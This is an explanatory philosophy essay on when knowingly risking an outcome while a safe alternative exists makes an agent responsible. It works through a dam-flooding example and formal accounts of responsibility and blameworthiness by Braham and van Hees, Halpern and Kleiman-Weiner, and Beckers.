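# Responsibility for knowingly risking an outcome when a safe alternative exists

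## What does the principle say, and what kind of responsibility does it mean?

In moral philosophy, to hold someone responsible for an outcome is to treat the outcome as her doing, something for which she has to answer. Philosophers disagree about when this is correct. Risky choices are among the harder cases, because a person who takes a risk usually neither wants the bad result nor expects it. One principle covers a particular kind of risky choice:

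*An agent who knows that an act might bring about an outcome, and knows of an alternative that certainly would not, is responsible for the outcome if the act brings it about.*

Suppose a dam operator finds debris blocking a channel. She can clear it quickly, with a 1% chance of flooding the village downstream, or slowly, finishing a day later with no chance of flooding it. She knows all this, chooses the quick method, and the village floods. Under the responsibility principle, she is responsible for the flood, even though it had only a 1% chance of happening.

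### The statement in symbols

Write A for the act, B for the alternative and O for the outcome. P(O | A) is the probability of O if the agent does A. The agent is responsible for O if all of the following hold:

1. The agent does A.
2. The agent correctly believes that P(O | A) > 0.
3. The agent knows of an available act B with P(O | B) = 0.
4. A brings about O.

In the dam example, P(O | A) is 0.01 and P(O | B) is 0. Any chance above zero, including certainty, meets the condition on risk, so the principle also covers an operator who sets out to flood the village.

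Philosophers disagree about what these numbers measure. Placani and Broadhead (2024), in *Risk and Responsibility in Context*, note that every interpretation of probability gives zero to an event that cannot occur. But a subjective interpretation treats a probability as someone's degree of belief, while a frequentist one treats it as a rate in some class of cases, such as one flood in every hundred quick clearings. The difference matters most when the probability is zero, because an operator who is fully convinced that the slow method is safe has a zero degree of belief in a flood even if she is wrong. The principle therefore requires that the slow method really be incapable of flooding the village and that the operator know this.

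An act that meets this test is a safe alternative, meaning safe with respect to O. It may still cause other kinds of harm. The slow method would be a safe alternative to risking the flood even if the day's delay left farms without water. An alternative that also brings no comparable harm of any other kind is *safe all told*, but the principle does not require this stronger property. The alternative must, however, be available. If the slow method needs a crane and the operator has none, the principle does not apply.

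The last condition requires the act to bring about the outcome. If the quick clearing goes well and a cloudburst floods the village that night, the operator did not bring about the flood. If no flood comes, she has no outcome to be responsible for, though people may still criticise her for taking the risk.

The agent must know about both the risk and the safe alternative. An operator who thinks both methods are harmless has no reason to wait a day for the village's sake. An operator who knows the risk but believes that every option might flood the village sees no way to keep it out of danger. *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation* (2021) contains a case like the second. An agent does not know whether an ice age is coming, and the same actions have opposite results depending on whether it is, so whatever the agent does may lead to the undesired outcome. In another of the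 paper's cases, an agent can shoot an innocent person with a gun that may or may not be loaded, but knows that not shooting would avoid the risk.

### Kinds of responsibility

"Responsibility" has several meanings, and the principle is about only one of them. The most basic is causal responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes a person who flips a switch and causes an explosion that she had no reason to expect. She still caused it, but her ignorance puts her moral responsibility in doubt.

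Vallentyne (2010), in *Brute Luck and Responsibility*, distinguishes agent-responsibility both from causing an outcome and from owing anything for it. Roughly, a person is agent-responsible for an outcome if her own autonomous choice caused it and she foresaw, or should reasonably have foreseen, that it would. Someone who lies on the beach all day is responsible for her sunburn, even if no moral question arises. Whether she owes compensation or deserves punishment for an outcome is a separate question, on which moral theories differ. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (2023) makes nearly the same distinction. It says an agent has "agentive" responsibility only if it knew that its actions could or would lead to the outcome, and it treats agentive responsibility as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility.

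The responsibility principle applies to these middle cases, and under it the operator has to answer for the flood. Whether she is blameworthy is a further question, as it is in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023). Nobody is blameworthy for an outcome without being responsible for it, but a judgement of blame also has to consider how bad the outcome was, what worse thing the act may have prevented, and what the agent stood to lose. If the operator cleared the channel quickly because a hospital was about to run out of water, she may have an adequate justification, but she still has to give it.

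The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) uses a stronger sense of "responsibility", equating being morally responsible for an action with being open to praise or blame for it. In that sense, the principle would claim much more, and the hospital case would look like a counterexample. The weaker sense used here makes the principle easier to defend but also means that it establishes less.

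In *No Fault Responsibility For Outcomes*, Adams (2014) asks how a person ought to act given their relation to an outcome, whereas most writers ask how others ought to treat that person. The operator who had the hospital to consider cannot regard the flood as she would regard one in another country. She has reason to explain herself to the villagers and help them rebuild, whether or not anyone has grounds to blame her.

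Legal liability differs from responsibility because it depends on the rules of a legal system, and either can exist without the other. The keeper of a tiger may have to pay for the harm it does after an escape that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. A statute may shield a public water authority from claims even when its operator is plainly responsible for a flood. The law also has its own category for conscious risk-taking, recklessness, which applies only where the risk was unreasonable to take.

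### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually name two conditions that a person must meet to be morally responsible for an action. The control condition is that she acted with enough freedom. The epistemic condition, or knowledge condition, is that she was aware of what she was doing and what might result, or should have been.

The principle applies to people who are in control of what they do. It mentions only knowledge, so the words "agent" and "available" have to imply control, or the principle would be false. Vallentyne doubts that a three-year-old, or a person in extreme panic, chooses autonomously enough to be responsible. Similarly, an operator with an overwhelming compulsion to finish every job on the day she starts it may be unable to choose the slow method, even though she knows about it and has the tools for it.

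The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which John presses a button on a wall, which starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. To be blameworthy, John arguably has to be aware of what he is doing, its moral significance, its possible consequences, and the fact that he could do something else. The principle requires awareness of consequences and alternatives, and awareness of the act more or less comes with them. It doesn't require awareness of moral significance, so an operator who fully understands the danger but sees nothing wrong in flooding a village still meets every condition. This omission is right for responsibility in the middle sense, though philosophers dispute whether such a person is also to blame.

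Philosophers also disagree about how exact the foresight must be. Zimmerman and Vargas require a belief that an event of just the kind that occurred might follow. Fischer and Tognazzini require only a more general belief, such as that somebody might get hurt. The symbolic statement of the principle uses the same letter, O, for what the agent foresaw and what happened, so the two have to match, but a single disaster can be described in many ways. Suppose the operator foresaw a flood, and the floodwater shorts a cable and burns down a barn. She is not responsible for the fire on the strict view, but she may well be on the general view. The principle is easiest to defend when the outcome is described as the agent herself thought of it.

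Requiring that the agent "knows" the risk may set the bar too high. In a case from Gideon Rosen, Dorfman puts what he believes is arsenic in his wife's tea. It is arsenic, and she dies. He bought it from a notorious liar who often sells sugar to would-be poisoners, so his belief was true, but he had no good evidence for it and did not strictly know. Rosen holds that Dorfman is just as blameworthy as if he had known. Some philosophers, including Timpe and Ginet, require that the true belief also be reasonable or justified. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* gives Rosen's argument as one reason why philosophers mostly write about awareness or true belief instead of knowledge. His argument is also why the symbolic version requires only a correct belief about the risk. Under that version, an operator who heard of the 1% chance from an unreliable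 colleague and believed him could not use her lack of knowledge as an excuse.

### A sufficient condition

The principle gives sufficient conditions for responsibility but does not claim they are necessary, so an agent who fails to meet them may still be responsible. Suppose the slow method carried a 0.1% chance of flooding the village instead of none. The operator would then have no safe alternative and the principle would not apply, yet she would have chosen ten times the danger to save a day. On Vallentyne's account, she is responsible to the extent that her choice raised the chance of the flood and she believed that it did. This account does not require a risk-free option. Beckers likewise requires only that the agent believe some other action would have let her avoid responsibility, and formal definitions differ in how they specify this condition.

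Some philosophers deny that responsibility requires alternatives. In Harry Frankfurt's 1969 example, as retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and is ready to interfere with Jones's deliberation if Jones hesitates. Jones performs the action for his own reasons, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he still seems responsible. Critics doubt that the example really removes every alternative. The responsibility principle is compatible with either view, because it treats a known alternative as part of what is enough for responsibility and doesn't cover people who have none.

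This also means that "there was no perfectly safe option" is a weak defence, because it rules out one basis for responsibility but others may still apply.

### Ignorance that is the agent's own fault

The most common of those other routes involves ignorance. Suppose the operator throws the safety manual away unread and so never learns that quick clearing can flood the village. The principle does not apply to her because she does not know of the risk, but few people would conclude that she is therefore not responsible.

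In a classic 1983 discussion, Holly Smith called a step like this a "benighting act", an act or omission that leaves the agent without a true belief about the wrongness of what she goes on to do. Most philosophers think that ignorance the agent is to blame for is not an excuse, or at least not a complete one, and that her blame for the later wrong derives from her blame for the earlier one. Smith is less sure of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* list her later work among the views on which responsibility has no distinct epistemic condition.

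Rosen asked where the earlier blame comes from. If the operator threw the manual away without knowing that it mattered, then on his view she is to blame for that only if some still earlier act of hers was blameworthy. This chain of blame can end only at something she did while believing that, all things considered, she ought not to do it, which philosophers call an akratic act. Rosen concludes that "the only possible locus of original responsibility is an akratic act", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this conclusion to an earlier argument by Zimmerman. It is probably rare for wrongdoing to begin with an akratic act, and outsiders can seldom confirm when it does, so much everyday blame would be unwarranted.

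Most philosophers think this shows that one of the premises is wrong, but they disagree about which. One reply is that a belief can count toward blame even when the person isn't thinking about it. For example, a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food still seems blameworthy. FitzPatrick argues that people can be culpable for ignorance that comes from laziness, arrogance or incuriosity, even if they never notice these faults in themselves. Guerrero's reply is closest to the responsibility principle. He holds that a person who is unsure whether an act is wrong can be blameworthy for doing it, because uncertainty about possible harm is itself a reason for restraint.

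Rosen's argument has an odd consequence for the original dam case, where the operator knows all the relevant facts. If she sincerely thinks that saving a day is worth a 1% chance of a flood, she does not act against her own judgement, and for Rosen she is blameworthy only if that mistake is her fault. But his conclusion is about blame, so someone who accepts it can still say that she must answer for the flood.

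## Why would knowing of a safe alternative make an agent responsible?

The argument for the responsibility principle is about excuses. A person whose act has led to something bad can often say something that spares her from having to answer for it. The dam operator might say that she could not have known the quick method was dangerous, or that the village might have flooded whatever she did. She can say neither if she knew about the danger and about the slow method. In steps, the argument goes like this:

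1. A person whose act brought about an outcome has to answer for it unless she has an excuse.
2. To have an excuse, she must have lacked control over the act, knowledge of what it might lead to, or a way of avoiding the outcome.
3. An agent who meets the conditions of the principle was in control of the act.
4. She knew that the act might bring about the outcome, so she cannot say "I could not have known".
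5. She knew of an available act that certainly would not bring it about, so she cannot say "whatever I did, it might have happened".
6. She therefore has no excuse and has to answer for the outcome.

Step 2 is the easiest to attack, because the conclusion follows only if the list of excuses is complete. A critic might add "the safe alternative would have demanded too much of me" or "I never meant it to happen". Step 1 is also questionable, because lacking an excuse may not be enough to make someone responsible. But besides lacking an excuse, the operator created the danger to the village by choosing the quick method, and she knew this when she chose it.

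### Three formal accounts

Braham and van Hees use nearly the same list in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009 draft; published in *Mind* in 2012). They hold a person morally responsible for an outcome if and only if she chose autonomously, her conduct was a causal factor in the outcome, and she had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

They use the NESS test for causation, which the legal theorist Richard Wright developed in work on tort law. A condition is a NESS cause of an outcome if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. This means that all the members of the set were present, together they were enough for the outcome, and the rest would not have been enough without that condition. Suppose three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger when any two of them could have managed it, but none could have alone. The rescue did not depend on any one walker, but each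 was a necessary member of a sufficient pair, so all three are NESS causes of the rescue.

In the dam example, suppose one bank in a hundred has a hidden weakness, and quick clearing floods the village whenever the bank is weak. The quick clearing and the weakness together are enough for a flood, but the weakness alone is not, because slow clearing would have left the bank standing. The quick clearing is therefore a NESS cause of the flood.

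Braham and van Hees state their account in game theory, where players know everything except what the other players will do. Beckers (2019), in *Formalizing the Causal Conditions for Moral Responsibility*, restates it in terms of the agent's beliefs. As before, A is the act, B an alternative and O the outcome. P now stands for the agent's own probabilities before she acts, and P(A causes O) is the probability that A will be a NESS cause of O if she does it. The agent is responsible for O if:

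- she chose A autonomously;
- A was a NESS cause of O; and
- she believed there was a reasonable alternative B with P(B causes O) < P(A causes O).

For the operator, P(A causes O) is 0.01 and P(B causes O) is 0. It is reasonable to ask someone to accept a day's delay rather than risk flooding a village, so she is responsible.

Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, written with Max Kleiman-Weiner, gives a degree of blameworthiness between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. It starts from the amount of probability that the agent could have removed by doing B instead of A:

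δ = max(0, P(O | A) − P(O | B))

It then reduces this amount if B would have cost more:

blameworthiness = δ × (N − max(0, c(B) − c(A))) / N

Here c(A) and c(B) are the expected costs of the two acts, which may include time, effort, distress or danger. Whoever makes the judgement chooses N, which must be larger than the cost of any available act. A larger N makes cost matter less. If there are several alternatives, the degree of blameworthiness is the highest value any of them gives.

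Suppose a day's delay costs the operator 10 units more than quick clearing and N is 100. Then δ is 0.01 and her blameworthiness is 0.01 × 90/100, or 0.009. If quick clearing had been certain to flood the village, her blameworthiness would have been 0.9. The 0.009 looks very low for a flooded village because the formula doesn't include how bad the outcome is. It also gives the same number whether or not the flood happens. For this reason, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat blameworthiness as only one ingredient of moral responsibility, alongside causation and intention.

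They apply the formula to one outcome at a time. In one of their examples, six people will die if the agent does nothing. If he pulls a lever, five will still die, but the sixth will die with a probability of only 0.2. If pulling the lever has no downside, an agent who does nothing has a blameworthiness of 0 for the five deaths and 0.8 for the sixth. So a better alternative makes an agent blameworthy for an outcome only if it was better with respect to that outcome. The responsibility principle has the same feature.

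The formula also works with probabilities other than the agent's own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who honestly believes a drug is harmless because he was too lazy to read the warnings. They would judge him by the probabilities he would have assigned if he had read the warnings. By that standard, an operator who threw away the safety manual without reading it gets the same 0.009 as one who read it.

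Beckers combines parts of both accounts. On this definition, an agent who does A is responsible for O if A caused O and there was an alternative B that met either of these conditions:

- P(O | A) > P(O | B); or
- P(O | A) = P(O | B), and P(A causes O) > P(B causes O).

An agent who wants to avoid responsibility should first make the outcome as unlikely as possible. If several acts make it equally unlikely, she should choose the one least likely to cause it. The operator fails at the first step because the chosen act gives the outcome a probability of 0.01, when an available alternative gives it a probability of 0.

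"Caused" has a slightly different meaning here, because the NESS test sometimes counts too many things as causes. Suppose two snipers are aiming at a victim, and the first is faster. If both fire, the first bullet kills the victim, who falls before the second arrives. If the first sniper doesn't fire, the second sniper's bullet kills the victim. On the NESS test, the first sniper's not firing is then a cause of the death, because it led to his bullet not hitting, which led to the other bullet hitting. Beckers therefore adds a condition and calls the result CNESS, for "counterfactual NESS". The agent must have had an alternative that would not have caused the outcome along the same chain or any part of it. Firing would have killed the victim through the first bullet, which is already a link in the chain, so not firing fails the new condition.

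The responsibility principle follows from Beckers's definition. If B certainly will not lead to O, then P(O | B) is zero, and any risk from A is greater than zero. So a known safe alternative always meets the condition about beliefs, and the principle already requires that A bring about O. The principle almost follows from Braham and van Hees's account too, but they also require the alternative to be reasonable. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives a number above zero in every such case, because N is always larger than the cost of the alternative, but the number may be very small.

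### If the slow method is not quite safe

Now suppose the slow method has a 0.4% chance of flooding the village. Quick clearing breaks the bank if it is weak, and slow clearing leaves the channel still half blocked if heavy rain comes early. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a weak bank and early rain never occur together, so each method's chance of being followed by a flood is also its chance of causing one. The operator knows all this, chooses the quick method to save a day, and the village floods.

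The principle no longer applies, but the formal accounts can still be used to assess responsibility. The table includes Beckers's degree of responsibility, which adds the difference between P(O | A) and P(O | B) to the difference between P(A causes O) and P(B causes O), multiplied by a weight α.

| Account | Slow method certainly safe | Slow method has a 0.4% chance of a flood |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility principle | Responsible | Does not apply |
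| Braham and van Hees, in terms of probabilities | Responsible, since 0.01 > 0 | Responsible, since 0.01 > 0.004 |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Blameworthy to degree 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 | Blameworthy to degree 0.006 × 0.9 = 0.0054 |
| Beckers | Responsible to degree 0.01 + 0.01α | Responsible to degree 0.006 + 0.006α |

On all three accounts, the operator is responsible or blameworthy because she could have made the flood, or her causing it, less likely. A completely safe alternative would lower that chance to zero, but her responsibility or blame does not depend on the reduction being that large.

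But certainty does make the case against her harder to dispute. If the slow method is certainly safe, any chance of a flood makes the other method riskier, and nobody has to measure that chance. If the slow method also carries some risk, the operator can argue about whether the true figures were 1% and 0.4% or the other way round. She can also truthfully say that the village would have been at some risk whatever she did. That excuse is weak when she more than doubled the risk, but it gets stronger as the two chances get closer.

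Certainty also makes the choice of definition matter less. In their 2009 draft, Braham and van Hees use no probabilities. They count the combinations of the agent's act with others' feasible acts in which she does not cause the outcome, and call the total the act's "avoidance potential". She is responsible if she caused the outcome and a reasonable alternative had a higher avoidance potential. In the dam example, nature can be treated as the other player, with three possible moves: a weak bank, early rain, or neither. The quick method causes a flood only with the weak bank and the slow method only with the early rain, so both have an avoidance potential of two. The operator would therefore not be responsible, even though her method was two and a half times as dangerous. This cannot happen if the slow method is certainly safe, because it then avoids causing a flood in every combination and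 the quick method does not, however finely one divides the possibilities.

One formal definition does require certainty. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* reports that Naumov and Tao define an agent as blameworthy for an outcome if it occurs and the agent could have done something guaranteed to prevent it in every possible state. The paper notes that this is stronger than its own notion of "passive responsibility", which requires only that the agent could have avoided the outcome given the actual state of the world and what everyone else actually did. An agent could meet that weaker condition without having any idea which act would have worked.

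### Responsibility for what one could not avoid

Unlike the responsibility principle, the principle of alternative possibilities holds that a person is morally responsible for what she has done only if she could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* connects this principle with criminal law, where responsibility requires a voluntary act that the accused had a "reasonable opportunity to avoid". Van Inwagen's (2025) *Free Will and Moral Responsibility* defends a cautious version, which requires only that on some occasion the person was able to act otherwise than she did.

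A person who was responsible but had no alternative would refute the principle of alternative possibilities, and Frankfurt offered his example of Black and Jones as such a case. Refuting the responsibility principle would require a different case, in which a person knew the risk, knew of a safe alternative, and brought about the outcome, but was not responsible for it.

In *The Inevitable*, Fischer and Ravizza (1992) extend Frankfurt's idea from actions to their consequences. In their case "Assassin", Sam decides to kill the mayor because he dislikes the mayor's policies. Sam's friend Jack, worried that Sam might waver, has secretly put a device in Sam's brain that would make him go through with it. Sam doesn't waver, the device does nothing, and he shoots the mayor. The mayor would have been shot whatever Sam decided, but Fischer and Ravizza hold Sam responsible both for shooting the mayor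 and for the fact that the mayor is shot.

The responsibility principle does not apply to Sam, because he was mistaken in believing that holding his fire was a safe alternative. The formal accounts still count him as responsible, because they go by what the agent believed, and Sam fired even though he thought the mayor would live if he did not. If this is right, the principle requires more than is necessary for responsibility, since a false belief in a safe alternative can make an agent responsible just as knowledge of one can. "It would have happened anyway" was true in Sam's case, but it does not excuse him, because it played no part in his decision. Fischer and Ravizza make this condition explicit by holding that an agent is responsible for a consequence only if he did not bring it about solely because he believed he could not prevent it.

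Sam must also have caused the death, which is less obvious when the mayor would have died anyway. The definition of causation that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use handles this by holding some of the actual facts fixed. For example, Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle, and Billy would have thrown his own rock if she had not. If we hold fixed that Billy did not throw, the bottle would have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. Similarly, if we hold fixed that Jack's device did nothing, the mayor would have lived without Sam's shot, so the shot is a cause of his death.

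These verdicts can depend on small details of the case. In another of Beckers's examples, Jones injects a patient he dislikes with a medicine that he knows will set off a fatal allergic reaction. Unknown to Jones, the patient has a disease that would have killed him at once without the medicine. According to Beckers, every counterfactual definition implies that the injection did not cause the death. But if a man behind a curtain is ready to shoot the patient if Jones holds back, many of the same definitions imply that the injection did cause it. On the NESS test, the injection is a cause in both cases. This dispute matters little for the responsibility principle. If the agent could have done something that certainly would not have led to the outcome, the outcome depended on her choice, and Beckers notes that such dependence is enough for causation on both the CNESS and the Halpern-Pearl definitions.

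People are sometimes not responsible for an outcome because they could not avoid it. In Fischer and Ravizza's case "Missile", Elizabeth has already launched a missile at Washington. Joan cannot keep it from hitting the city, but she uses a weapon to deflect it to a less populous part. Fischer and Ravizza hold her responsible for the missile hitting one part of Washington instead of another, but not for it hitting Washington.

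Neither Sam nor Joan could have prevented the outcome, so Fischer and Ravizza need some other difference between them. Their test holds fixed how the agent came to act and how the act led to the consequence. It then removes anything that did not actually happen but would have led to the same consequence. If a different act would then have avoided the consequence, the agent can be responsible. Jack's device never intervened, so the test removes it, and the mayor would have lived if Sam had not fired. But Elizabeth's launch actually happened, so the test keeps it, and the missile hits Washington whatever Joan does.

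The responsibility principle fits these verdicts on Joan if one describes the outcomes separately. She had no safe alternative with respect to the bombing of Washington, so the principle doesn't apply to that outcome. Leaving the missile alone was a safe alternative with respect to the bombing of the less populous part. She therefore has to answer for that part being hit, and she has a good answer.

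Sartorio (2003), in *The Causal and the Moral*, explains similar cases through causation. In her case "Switch", a runaway train is heading for a man stuck on the track. Someone flips a switch and sends the train onto a side track, but the side track rejoins the main one before reaching him, and he dies. Sartorio proposes that if something caused an effect, its absence would not have caused that effect too. Flipping the switch and leaving it alone contribute equally to the death, so neither should count as a cause. An agent with a safe alternative is never in this position, because that alternative would not have led to the outcome. Sartorio also argues that people can be responsible for things they did not cause. If she is right, some people are responsible even though the principle does not cover them. This is consistent with the principle, which gives only a sufficient condition for responsibility.

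### Snipers and a bomb

In the hardest cases for the formal accounts, several people each do something that would be enough to bring about the outcome. Braham and van Hees describe two snipers who shoot a victim at the same moment. Either bullet would have been fatal by itself, so each shot is a NESS cause of the death. But if each sniper is certain that the other will fire, each believes that the victim will die whether or not he shoots. δ is then zero for both, and neither is blameworthy on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula.

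Beckers finds it unacceptable that nobody should be responsible for this death. Fischer and Ravizza argue similarly about two assassins, Charlie and Betty, who know nothing of each other. If Betty's presence excused Charlie, his would excuse her too, and nobody would be responsible for killing the president. Such gaps in responsibility become a larger problem for organised groups.

Braham and van Hees avoid the problem because they ask whether the agent could have avoided *causing* the death. A sniper who cannot save the victim by holding his fire can still avoid being one of the killers. Beckers reaches the same verdict through the definition's second condition, because firing leaves the chance of death unchanged but raises the sniper's chance of causing it from zero to one. Beckers also cites "Missile 2", a case from Fischer and Ravizza's later work. The agent in that case knows that the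 outcome will follow whatever she does, but she is still responsible because she chooses to cause it.

But the chance of causing an outcome can also be misleading, as another of Beckers's examples shows. Two assassins each control one of two switches on a bomb with three detonators. The first detonator works if only the first assassin's switch is on, the second if only the second assassin's is on, and the third whenever the first assassin's is on. The second assassin thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the first will turn his switch on. He turns on his own, which raises the chance of an explosion from 0.6 to 1. The first assassin leaves his switch off, so the second assassin causes the explosion.

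The second assassin seems clearly responsible, yet turning his switch on made him less likely to *cause* the explosion. If his switch is on, he is a cause only if the other switch is off, which has a probability of 0.4. If his switch is off, he is a cause if the other switch is on, which has a probability of 0.6. This is because the first detonator works only when his own switch is off, even though the third would set off the bomb anyway. On Braham and van Hees's account, stated in terms of probabilities, he is not responsible. He is blameworthy on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, because δ is 0.4, and responsible on Beckers's definition, because it puts the chance of the outcome before the chance of causing it.

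The responsibility principle does not apply to the snipers who are certain of each other, or to the second assassin, because none of them had an alternative that ruled out the outcome. These cases show only that people can be responsible without such an alternative. If the second assassin had known that the first would leave his switch off, leaving his own off would have been safe. His chances of seeing an explosion and of causing one would both have been zero, and the three accounts would agree about him.

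Suppose one sniper reliably fires, the other almost never does, and this time both shoot. On Beckers's measure, the reliable sniper is more responsible, because he expected the victim to live if he did not shoot. Beckers cites a study by Kirfel and Lagnado in which people judged similarly. When either of two acts was enough for the outcome, they thought an agent who acted typically was more responsible than one who acted atypically. When both acts were needed, they judged the reverse, which also fits the measure. This supports the idea that responsibility depends on how much the agent thought her choice would matter, though it does not show that people judge correctly.

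### Cases that could count against the principle

A real counterexample would need an agent who knew of a safe alternative but still had a good excuse. One possible excuse is that the operator did not intend the flood. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that people usually do not hold each other responsible for accidents, and the flood is unintended on their definition. The test is whether she would still prefer the quick method if both methods led to the same outcome for the village, namely whatever the quick method would produce. She would, because it still saves a day, so the flood was not part of what she was trying to achieve. If moral responsibility requires intending the outcome, the principle is false.

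Their own examples suggest that an agent can be blameworthy for an outcome without intending it. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one intends only to save the five, yet they call him fully blameworthy for the one death, in a sense that leaves open whether his reason justifies it. They also describe a surgeon who removes part of a patient's lung to treat cancer, and the patient dies. The surgeon did not intend the death either, but he had no other way to save the patient. The operator knew he had a way to protect the village, so the flood is not an accident in the sense that usually excuses people.

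A more serious difficulty is that the alternative may require a great sacrifice from the agent. Braham and van Hees imagine a carjacker who threatens to kill a driver unless he hands over his car, which the carjacker says he will use in a bank robbery. The driver complies, and innocent people get hurt in the robbery. Braham and van Hees do not hold the driver responsible, because nobody could reasonably demand that he risk his life by refusing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner make a similar point about Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. In that case δ is 1, the highest possible value, but Bob's blameworthiness is close to zero because of the sacrifice required.

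A version of the dam example avoids the complication of the robbers' choices. Suppose that to clear the channel slowly, the operator would have to stand in it for hours, which would almost certainly kill her. She uses the quick method, and the village floods. She knew the risk and knew of an alternative that was safe for the village, so she is responsible under the principle. On Braham and van Hees's account she is not, because they count only alternatives that one could reasonably ask her to take.

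Part of this disagreement is about words. Braham and van Hees want to know who deserves praise, blame or sanctions. Under the principle, the operator only has to answer for the flood, and she can answer that the alternative would have killed her. Someone who still thinks it wrong to call her responsible could read "available" in the principle as "reasonably available". That would remove the counterexample, but people who disagree about how much one could ask of the operator would then also disagree about whether she is responsible at all. Braham and van Hees deliberately leave open what makes a demand reasonable.

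## How small can the chance be, and can good reasons excuse taking it?

The dam operator took a 1% chance of flooding a village, which is a large risk to run with other people's lives. Suppose instead that a woman drives to the shops for milk, a trip with a one in ten million chance of killing somebody. She drives carefully, but a tyre bursts and her car kills a cyclist. She knew that driving sometimes kills people, and she could have stayed at home. If "might" covers any chance above zero, as it does in the symbolic version of the principle, she is responsible for the cyclist's death just as the operator is responsible for the flood. Almost everything people do carries some such chance, so somebody would be responsible for almost any accident.

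The words "certainly would not" cause the opposite problem. Hansson (2004) observes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that people very rarely know probabilities with certainty, except in textbook cases with dice and coins assumed to be fair. If staying at home must have exactly zero chance of killing a cyclist, it fails the test, because she might leave the gas on and cause an explosion that kills him as he rides past. The operator has the same problem, since no engineer could rule out every way slow clearing might break the bank.

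Critics can use this to pose a dilemma. If both phrases are read strictly, the principle applies to almost nobody, because hardly anyone has a safe alternative. If only "certainly" is relaxed, it applies to nearly every accident. If both are relaxed, someone has to specify how far.

Nobody can keep every remote possibility in mind. Hansson describes how people treat many uncertain beliefs as settled but reopen them when more depends on the answer. For example, a man looking for mislaid ammunition opens a revolver, checks it carefully and says he knows it is empty. If somebody then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he can reasonably refuse and say that he may have made a mistake.

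In this everyday sense, the driver knows that staying at home will not kill a cyclist, and the operator knows that slow clearing will not flood the village. But the more people live below the dam, the more she should check before calling the slow method certain to be safe, so the principle would be hardest to apply when the most lives are at stake.

### Which outcome?

Whether a safe alternative exists depends partly on how one describes the outcome. If the outcome is "a death in an accident with a car I am driving", a woman can be certain without measuring anything that staying at home is safe, because she can't have such an accident when she isn't driving. If the outcome is "a death on the road today", she has no safe alternative, because people will die on the roads whether she drives or not.

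The dam example also depends on how the outcome is described. A cloudburst could flood the village whichever method the operator uses, so no method is certain to avoid the outcome "the village floods". The slow method is safe only if the outcome is described more narrowly, such as "clearing the channel floods the village".

But if the description of the outcome may mention the agent's own act, some alternative will always count as safe. In the version where quick clearing has a 1% chance of causing a flood and slow clearing a 0.4% chance, slow clearing is certain not to lead to "a flood caused by quick clearing", and the same holds with the methods swapped. The operator would then be responsible for a flood whichever method she chose, and the requirement of a safe alternative would not exclude any cases.

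One way to stop this is to describe the outcome in terms that matter to the people it affects. Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, holds that people are answerable for a foreseen side-effect only if it gives them a reason against the act. Someone who crosses a snowy lawn knows she will leave footprints, but she usually has nothing to explain, because there is usually no reason to keep the snow unmarked. The villagers have a reason to object to the operator flooding them, but no reason to care which of her methods causes the flood. So the description should cover both methods and leave out the cloudburst. For the driver, the same rule gives the description "something I do kills somebody". Staying at home is then almost safe, but the gas explosion is still possible, so the problem of remote chances remains.

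Choosing a description is also partly a moral decision. Duff discusses a Mr Hills, who tried to stop an arrest because he thought the police officer had the wrong person. Hills admitted that he meant to impede the arrest but denied that he meant to obstruct the officer in his duty. The court convicted him, in effect treating the two as the same. Duff argues that the judges had to decide whether the officer or a bystander should judge what the officer's duty was, because they could not have settled the question by studying the words. Similarly, someone who calls the outcome "a death in a car I am driving" has already taken a view about what drivers should answer for.

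### Thresholds and comparisons

The simplest fix is to ignore any chance below some figure, such as one in a million. "Might" would then mean a chance above that figure, and "certainly would not" a chance below it. The driver would no longer count as having risked the cyclist's life, but the operator would still count as having risked the flood.

Small chances add up. If ten million people each make a drive with a one in ten million chance of killing somebody, the chance of at least one death is about 63%. Each driver's risk is below the threshold, so under the principle none of them would be responsible for a death, even though one was more likely than not.

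Who is choosing also matters. *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma, 2022) compares the owner of a self-driving car, who faces one situation at a time, with its designers, whose decisions affect the behaviour of many cars. Thoma argues that the designers should consider the combined effect across all those cars. The risk of a manoeuvre could therefore be below the threshold for the owner and far above it for the designers.

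A single figure also doesn't reflect how bad the harm would be. A figure that suits a broken window will not suit a flooded village, let alone the human extinction that some people fear from advanced AI.

Hansson shows why it would be a mistake to ignore risks just because they are too small to detect, even though this rule might avoid the need for an arbitrary figure. Suppose a chemical raises the rate of lung cancer among a thousand people from 10% to 10.5%. It gives five of them cancer, but nobody could tell this increase from random variation. If a different chemical also gives five people in a thousand cancer, but it is a liver cancer that hardly anyone else gets, doctors can identify every victim.

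Hansson says that, as a rough rule, studies of disease reliably detect a risk only if it raises the existing rate by a tenth or more. The most common fatal diseases each kill about 10% of people, so studies may miss an extra 1% chance of dying from one of them, which is as large as the chance the operator took with the village.

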